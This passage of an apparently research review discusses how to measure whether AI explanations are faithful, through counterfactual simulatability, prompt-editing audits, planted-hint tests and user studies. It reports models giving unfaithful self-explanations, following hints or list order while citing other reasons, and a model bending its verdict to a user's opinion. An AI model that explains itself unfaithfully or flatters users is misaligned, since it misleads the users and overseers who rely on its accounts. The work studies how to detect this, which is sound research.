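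Other experiments show how strongly models follow supplied text. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted wrong or irrelevant reasoning into models' chains of thought and let them continue. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The larger models could nearly always recognise irrelevant reasoning when asked about it, but often continued it when it appeared in their own chains of thought.

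Supplied reasoning can also reveal the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning. On competition mathematics, when the models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of first correct answers came only after the right answer had appeared in the text. When the models could continue reasoning, 88% came before the right answer had appeared, so partial reasoning can help before it states the answer. Pal and colleagues removed stated answers, but a medical calculation that stops just before the final sum reveals nearly as much.

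Shared training is another possible cause of agreement. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a bias towards a particular explanation, and at least three of the five models in their study come from the Qwen family. *CoT-X* (2025), which tested 64 pairs of models, found that reasoning transfers better within a family than between families. This could be because related models write in compatible formats or have similar knowledge, neither of which would make the reasoning more correct.

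A useful control would give the models equally fluent reasoning that contains a deliberate error. If their answers agreed just as often, the agreement would show only that the models follow the text they are given.

A chain of thought may reason correctly about a problem and still misstate why the model gave its answer. Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant because of a sentence about religion, but its chain of thought mentions only debt. Other models given this chain of thought might all refuse too, because the argument about debt is convincing, and they would then agree perfectly even though the explanation is false. If the first model had instead written that it refused because of the applicant's religion, the other models might well have rejected that reasoning and approved the loan, so the faithful explanation would have scored worse than the unfaithful one.

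This can happen because the experiment changes what the other models receive, while causal faithfulness concerns what the first model would do if the debt or the sentence about religion changed. Pal and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate property, and Cheng and colleagues warn against taking successful transfer as evidence of it. Agreement may be closer to plausibility, since participants in Pal and colleagues' small study with 15 researchers tended to prefer the explanations that produced more agreement. Testing whether a chain of thought is true of the model that wrote it requires using it to predict that model's decisions on altered applications.

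## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour

If a lending model refuses an applicant and gives high debt as its reason, a reader should expect the model to approve the same person with much less debt, and to refuse them again if only their job title changes. Researchers can check both predictions by running the model on the altered applications. Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for language models called counterfactual simulatability, in which the observer predicts the model's answer to a changed input.

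This tests causal faithfulness and generality together. Predictions based on debt should go wrong if debt had nothing to do with the refusal, or if it mattered for this applicant but doesn't matter for similar ones. The score can't distinguish these two cases, but in both the explanation is unreliable for the next application.

Changing the input also avoids most of the ties that Zaman and Srivastava found when another model had to predict only the original answer. For example, debt and religion could each explain the same refusal, but the two explanations lead to different predictions once someone lowers the debt.

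The observer is usually a second language model, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply. It would often be right without any explanation, so researchers have it predict once with the explanation and once without. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

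If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, so the explanation has removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same gain. A negative gain means the observer did better without the explanation.

### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including the leading proprietary models of late 2025. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is about to leave. For six of the datasets, the changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. The seventh consisted of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and the changed version had different numbers of each type of person. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and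 averaged the results over five observer models.

Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
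| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

The last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% among the models reported. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

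This column probably overstates how often explanations mislead, because it includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway and cases where the model's answer varies from one run to the next. But this variation explains only part of the errors. An observer that always predicted the model's most common answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the gain from the explanations.

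The averages also don't show how much the gain varied between tasks. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30.4%.

### Where the gain comes from

Any explanation, whoever wrote it, might help an observer just by drawing attention to relevant facts. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

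Little of the gain in these figures depends on such knowledge. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with outside explanations. Across the five families, outside explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations, although each outside model was explaining its own answer, which matched the other model's, and had no information about that model.

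Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the observers. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation that only made the original answer sound firm could have much the same effect. The two strongest observers were the least prone to this error, and their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

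In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several kinds of explanation this way. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages, and had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The explanations included feature attributions put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence", and rationales that the models wrote themselves. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

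| Explanation | Increase across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most important word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model to read more smoothly | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

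The reworded attributions did much worse than the sentences they were based on, so fluency clearly wasn't enough. But the ranking may show which explanations reveal the most about the passage. GPT-5 mini received the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so an explanation that quoted or summarised the passage supplied missing facts. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would call a question about the Eastern office unanswerable.

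Two controls suggest that such facts account for much of the benefit, but not all. For Llama 3 8B, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, while the sentence with the highest attribution added 16.9. Llama's step-by-step reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of its own answers and an average of 18.2 to predictions of the other two models' answers. The results also depended on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the benefit of Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the benefit of its reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9.

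### Predicting well for the wrong reason

An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's decisions while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a lending model refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else, but says it refuses people because of low income. In the bank's records, 90% of people from that district have low incomes, and 90% of people elsewhere have high ones. An observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict 90% of the model's decisions on other applications from these records. If accuracy without the explanation was 70%, the normalised gain is 0.67, better than any model's average in Mayne and colleagues' study. But if a researcher raises only the incomes of refused low-income applicants, the observer will predict approval every time and always be wrong.

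So the score depends on which inputs the researcher tries. Mayne and colleagues used existing records because artificial edits can create people who couldn't exist, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. They also wanted to change two features at once, since models may combine features in ways that single changes don't reveal. But when two features usually occur together, unusual combinations are needed to show which one the model uses. Choosing between existing records and artificial edits is similar to choosing between observational and interventional Shapley values. Observational values are based on realistic inputs, and they can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

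For Qwen 3 32B, the gain also fell as the changed inputs differed from the original in more features. Predictions about distant inputs start to depend on what else the observer knows about the model. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains the answer by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, even if the explanation was faithful.

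A normalised gain therefore depends on the observers and the changes tested, as well as on the explanations. Someone who suspects religious discrimination should ask for predictions on pairs of applications that differ only in religion, because a high average over ordinary applications could hide a complete failure on those pairs.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Most real uses of language models look nothing like a table of patients. CHIVE, a system that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searches real conversations for odd behaviour and looks for its causes by editing the prompts. For the data used in evaluation, it works in four steps:

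1. A target model answers thousands of prompts 30 times each. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
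4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the cause that Opus proposes, and CHIVE discards poorly supported cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function, randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the top of the range at 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this kind of mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently led Gemma to treat the inputs as limits.

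CHIVE also finds unfaithful self-explanations. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, 30 times out of 30, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved to the end of the list, Qwen chose it only 4 times out of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, so the causes Opus proposes don't have to be correct. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the cases in between so that chance is less likely to decide the label. The false claims are fairly hard to spot, since Opus considered each of those edits promising enough to try. The researchers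 also removed claims with vague causes, effects they couldn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

### Three tools that didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools for reading activations: an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. An observer model read the conversation and a claim, could use one of the tools up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The table gives the scores for claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

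| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any observer's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more tool use and including the claims the researchers had filtered out made no difference.

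The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal connection for only three of 479 true claims. Its descriptions could also mislead the observer. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, one of whom is called xQc, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't affect the lookup.

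The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where an investigator looks for behaviour deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think that trained-in behaviour shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, while natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt.

They allowed only tools that read activations, so their result doesn't count against methods such as activation patching, which intervene on the model. They excluded interventions because these would come close to running the experiment that the observer was supposed to predict. They also concede that anyone who can run the model could try the edit. Tools that read activations matter most for questions that a prompt edit can't settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. But the tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust them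 less on the questions that a prompt edit can't settle.

### Why the two studies disagree about self-explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers the target model's own explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve any of the five observers' predictions when the models had no special training. Mayne and colleagues had found gains for every model they tested, including 29.2% for Qwen3-8B.

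The choice of models can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because both used Qwen3-8B. That model reasoned before answering only in Mayne and colleagues' study, but the Gemma models had gains of up to 36.5% without reasoning. The strength of the observers can't explain the difference either, because Karvonen and colleagues used both weak and strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks are responsible. A patient record lists about a dozen possible causes, and an explanation can identify which mattered. In a long conversation, the cause might be the name of a parameter or the order of a list. CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised Opus, and such behaviour is likely to have causes that an ordinary explanation wouldn't include.

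The studies also differ in what observers saw without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues' observers saw only the model's choice between two answers, whereas those in the CHIVE study saw its entire response, which may already have contained most of what a self-explanation would add.

The difference in tasks seems to matter most, though nobody has varied these factors one at a time. If it does matter most, self-explanations are useful when the possible causes are few and already listed, and much less useful when a model does something that puzzles its developers.

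### Planted hints

Researchers who train models to explain themselves usually rely on planted hints. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model's answer changes, the hint mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to unfaithful explanations by showing that models often follow such hints while giving other reasons.

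Mayne and colleagues object that newer models increasingly ignore hints, so the test will stop detecting unfaithful explanations even if models keep giving them. But hints still influence some models. In Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), hints changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave to general-knowledge questions.

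Hase and Potts train a model on reasoning that lets an observer predict its answer to the changed question. If its original reasoning fails to do this, the model rewrites it to admit the influence of the hint. They measure success with

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

An observer that never suspects a hint scores zero, even if most answers were uninfluenced. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points. In one example, a user described eating her husband's last donut, asked whether this was wrong, and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model still gave in to her, but its reasoning now revealed this. It first concluded that eating the donut was wrong, then continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

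The improvement was much smaller on general questions, where the changed input was a related question, such as one asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, an observer that saw only the model's answers also improved, so the model had become more consistent without its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on hints didn't carry over to general questions, or vice versa. It didn't even carry over to hints against an answer. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B, its score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but in a separate training run it rose only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

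A model could do well on tests with planted hints just by learning to check the prompt for a suggested answer and mention it. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model can explain its other decisions.

### Training on more varied behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B each on roughly 40,000 CHIVE claims about the model's own behaviour. The models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would have changed what they did. This ability carried over to conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that hadn't supplied any training data. On new claims, both models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8.

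The training also carried over to planted hints. In one test, a user asked for a moral judgement and stated an opinion, and the model then had to say whether its verdict would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less on this test, going from recognising none of the cases where the opinion had mattered to recognising 11%.

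Results were worse when the models had to name a cause themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained them to write full explanations, with examples of edits that would change the behaviour. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong. Training hasn't yet reliably taught models to name causes themselves, which is the more useful skill because a user who asks why a model did something usually doesn't have a list of edits to ask about.

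Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had more success with a much simpler kind of explanation. They used a removal method to find the word that mattered most to a classification, then trained two older models to name it. For the larger model, the share of named words whose removal changed its judgement of a text's sentiment rose from 14% to 26%. Training on one format of explanation also improved others, such as rewriting the text so that the model would change its answer. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test resembles the method that produced the training examples. The low scores don't all reflect unfaithful explanations, because text is often redundant and removing an important word may leave the judgement unchanged.

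### Privileged access

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks, or it may know only its own habits, which an observer could learn by watching it. To tell which, researchers can train the model and a second model on the same data about the first, then compare how well each predicts the first model's behaviour.

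Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, with Qwen3-8B as the model to be explained. In one task, the explainer had to predict what would happen if researchers patched an activation from one run into another, for example from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". In the other, it had to predict how removing a hint would affect the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was exactly right.

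| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Li and colleagues take Qwen's advantage as evidence of privileged access. But Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same two models and CHIVE claims, and found no advantage. Llama and Qwen were equally good at predicting Qwen's behaviour, and also at predicting Llama's. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that the behaviour was so varied that both models were still learning the target's general patterns and would need more data before privileged access could help.

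The tasks in Li and colleagues' study may also favour the model itself for simpler reasons. To predict its answer without a hint, Qwen can just work out the question again, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would say. In the patching task, the explainer receives the activation as part of its input, and Qwen's activations are in a form that Qwen can process. In a related experiment that supports this, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates particular features in Llama 3.1 8B. Its close relative Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved greatly after the researchers aligned its activations with those of the smaller model. These advantages help a model produce explanations without requiring it to observe its own reasoning.

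A model's familiarity with its own habits could also explain why Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations. Their outside models had seen none of the target model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained their outside models on about 24,000 examples of the target's behaviour, and those models predicted it as well as the target did. Mayne and colleagues could check this by showing the outside models many of the target's earlier decisions before asking them to explain a new one. If the gap then disappeared, an independent auditor with enough examples could explain a lender's model as well as the model could explain itself.

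## User studies as an approximation

The observers in the previous section were language models. Researchers had already run similar tests on people, reasoning that if people who see an explanation predict or correct a model better than people who don't, those who saw it have probably learned something true about the model.

This inference can fail in two ways. People may do better for another reason, such as the explanation drawing their attention to a useful fact about a loan applicant rather than about the model. The explanation may also be true even if people do no better, because they couldn't use it.

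### What each measure can show

| What participants do | What an improvement suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | The explanation contains information about the model that holds for the inputs tested | The explanation gives away the output, or the named cause usually occurs together with the real one |
| Choose the better of two models | The explanation exposes a weakness in one of them | The better model happens to have nicer-looking explanations |
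| Find an error in the model or its training data | The explanation exposes that kind of error | Participants suspected the error anyway |
| Make decisions with the model's help | The explanation is useful for the job | The model's output helps by itself, or participants take more care |
| Rate their trust or satisfaction | Participants like the explanation | Any convincing explanation, true or false |

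Prediction comes closest of these to testing causal faithfulness, as long as the supposed cause has changed in some of the inputs. The inputs also determine how broadly the study tests whether the explanation generalises. Applications from a new group of customers test this more broadly than edited copies of one application, which cover little.

A user study in which participants choose a model or find an error tests only whether an explanation reveals a particular difference or fault, and the explanation may still be wrong about everything else.

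Joint decisions are harder to interpret. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which five anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. No group had the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Ratings of trust are even weaker evidence. The paper cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that explanations can manipulate people into trusting biased models.

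### How few papers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

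The true share is probably higher. The search combined words like "user" and "human" with words like "test", "trial" and "interview", but not with "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". The total also includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, whether or not it proposes a method. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of papers that introduced a method at a major conference. Suh and colleagues say that even if their own figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a human test.

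Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and others recruited only two or three experts. Many did little more than ask participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or compare it with an obviously worse one.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, using models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes from census records. The students studied 16 of a model's decisions without explanations and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and made the predictions again. In a second test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of its decision on the original input.

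LIME raised users' accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71%. Prototype, which explains a decision by showing a similar known case, raised accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points, from 63%. These were the only statistically significant results among the 20 that Hase and Bansal reported by type of data and test, and chance alone would produce about one. Prototype is also a model designed to explain itself, so its result doesn't show that the method can explain an existing model.

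In one failure, an explanation was too narrow to help students predict a model's rating of an edited review. The model had rated the original review positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule didn't apply.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 online participants. They showed explanations only while participants were learning about the model, then tested them on new images without explanations. They assigned different people to each condition, so nobody could improve just by seeing the same images twice. Their measure is a ratio:

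utility = accuracy after learning with explanations / accuracy after learning without them

A utility above 1 means the explanations helped. As a control, one group saw maps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each image and did not depend on the model. The table shows four of the seven kinds of map.

| Map shown during learning | Husky or wolf | Type of leaf | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
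| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Eye-catching parts of the image | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Explanations helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background and a map could make that obvious. They didn't help with the ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. A map shows which region of an image mattered but not what about that region mattered. Colin and colleagues found that difficulty in identifying what mattered seemed to be a better predictor of failure than the faithfulness metrics, which were based on removing pixels and didn't predict which methods would help people.

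*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in a study with 166 participants. Grad-CAM helped people most in judging how well a classifier would perform, but guided backpropagation scored best on mathematical metrics. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ between methods. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so the mismatch may show that the metrics are poor, not that faithfulness makes no difference to people.

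### Setting the correctness of an explanation in advance

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made explanations whose correctness they controlled, so that they did not have to rely on metrics. Their 200 participants saw jagged line graphs, each 200 points long. The researchers had added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each line. A simulated AI labelled lines with an added peak A and lines with an added valley B. The line's random movements were about as large as the added peak or valley, so participants needed the explanation, a highlighted region, to find it.

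For one group, the region behind the highlight matched the peak or valley exactly. For the others, the researchers moved the region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 practice graphs with feedback, then for 20 test graphs without it. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy on the test | Described the right pattern |
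|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with both no drop and a drop of 0.148. The researchers detected no drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as 0.10.

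Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing, so it had little room to fall. An easier task might have shown a difference between 70% and 55%. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

The averages don't show how scores were split among the 51 participants who had fully correct explanations. Of these, 23 scored at least 0.8, while many of the others stayed near 0.5. So a correct explanation doesn't guarantee understanding, and a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that people will be able to use a method's explanations.

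Inferring faithfulness from understanding worked better. Nobody whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct scored above 0.75, so a participant who scored 0.8 must have seen explanations that were at least 85% correct. This inference works only because Baer and colleagues removed other ways to score well, such as knowing the subject. Poor scores are much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because many people scored badly even with perfect explanations.

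Even a good prediction score doesn't show that someone has understood the model's rule. Of the 23 participants who were shown fully correct explanations and predicted well, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 described none. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without working out what defined the two classes. An auditor who has to report why a model refuses people could therefore predict its decisions correctly and still report the wrong reason.

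### Fraud analysts

The participants in that experiment had little information besides the highlight, but professionals usually know a lot about their cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations on three analysts who review suspicious purchases for an online retailer. The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the details of each purchase. Adding a model's fraud score made them less accurate, and adding explanations as well restored some of the lost accuracy. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

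Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts in more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas the earlier study had adjusted the data so that half of the purchases were fraudulent. They also let analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague, and measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. In their calculation, approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its value, and blocking an honest one cost 0.8 times its value. They added two controls, in which the "explanation" listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

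| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and model's score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made analysts faster. The three real explanation methods didn't significantly change the revenue lost, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% when they had only the score.

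Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP the first explanation and the two controls last, so practice may have affected the times. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that explanations improve decisions, because the gain found in the earlier study disappeared under realistic conditions.

Analysts checking purchases for fraud did about as well with random features as with real explanations, so the task couldn't distinguish true explanations from false ones. The result therefore isn't evidence that SHAP or LIME was unfaithful. Analysts need to know whether a purchase is fraudulent, and even a perfect explanation of the model's score may add nothing to the details already on their screens.

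### People compared with language models

Language models may not respond to explanations in the same way as people. Hong and Roth compared the two in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The participants did this both with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

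With the explanation, people's accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, which could be due to chance with about 700 predictions in each condition. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models seemed to benefit far more. Across a wider set of questions and explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 0.30 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one.

Part of that gain may come from how the researchers scored the judges. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 0.405 on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Judges could apparently decline to guess, which would count as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by making it answer more often.

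On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may therefore be larger than people would get from the same explanations.

Hong and Roth also asked participants to give reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and one participant inferred that it would answer that police officers were in danger. The participant had predicted correctly before seeing the explanation and incorrectly afterwards.

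### Do people just reward plausible explanations?

A common objection to user studies is that they measure plausibility instead of faithfulness, because people prefer explanations that are simple and match their expectations. This objection is largely right about ratings. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of the model's output. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people given explanations that were 55% correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group on average did little better than guessing.

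Prediction tasks are less vulnerable because researchers compare each answer with what the model actually does. Someone who believes an attractive but false explanation should make more mistakes, provided the researchers have closed off other ways to succeed. Hase and Bansal did this with four controls:

- They tested students on different inputs from the ones they explained, or on edited versions, so that an explanation couldn't give away the answer.
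- They measured the improvement over what students had learned from the same examples without explanations.
- They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer to each question.
- They required a prediction for every input, so that an explanation covering only a few cases gained no advantage.

The third control matters most here. If a model usually does what people expect, an explanation that confirms their expectations will seem to help them predict it. Including many of the model's mistakes prevents this.

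The control maps of Colin and colleagues support this reply. The maps highlighted parts of the image that naturally attract attention, but people who learned from them did little or no better than people who saw no map.

Even well-designed user studies can favour simple explanations. Suppose a lender's model relies mainly on debt but also has a complicated rule that affects one applicant in fifty. People may predict its decisions better from an explanation that omits the rule, because that explanation is easier to remember. Prediction scores therefore depend on both how true an explanation is and how easy it is to use. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making every highlight look alike and changing only its position, but this is rarely possible when comparing real methods.

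### Simulated users

Some researchers replace participants with a computer program that has no preference for plausible explanations. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) do this with SimEvals, which they describe in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They pair the information a participant would see, such as an application and its explanation, with the correct answer to the question the participant would face. They train a model on many of these pairs and test it on new ones. If the model does better with one type of explanation than another, the first type contains more information relevant to the question.

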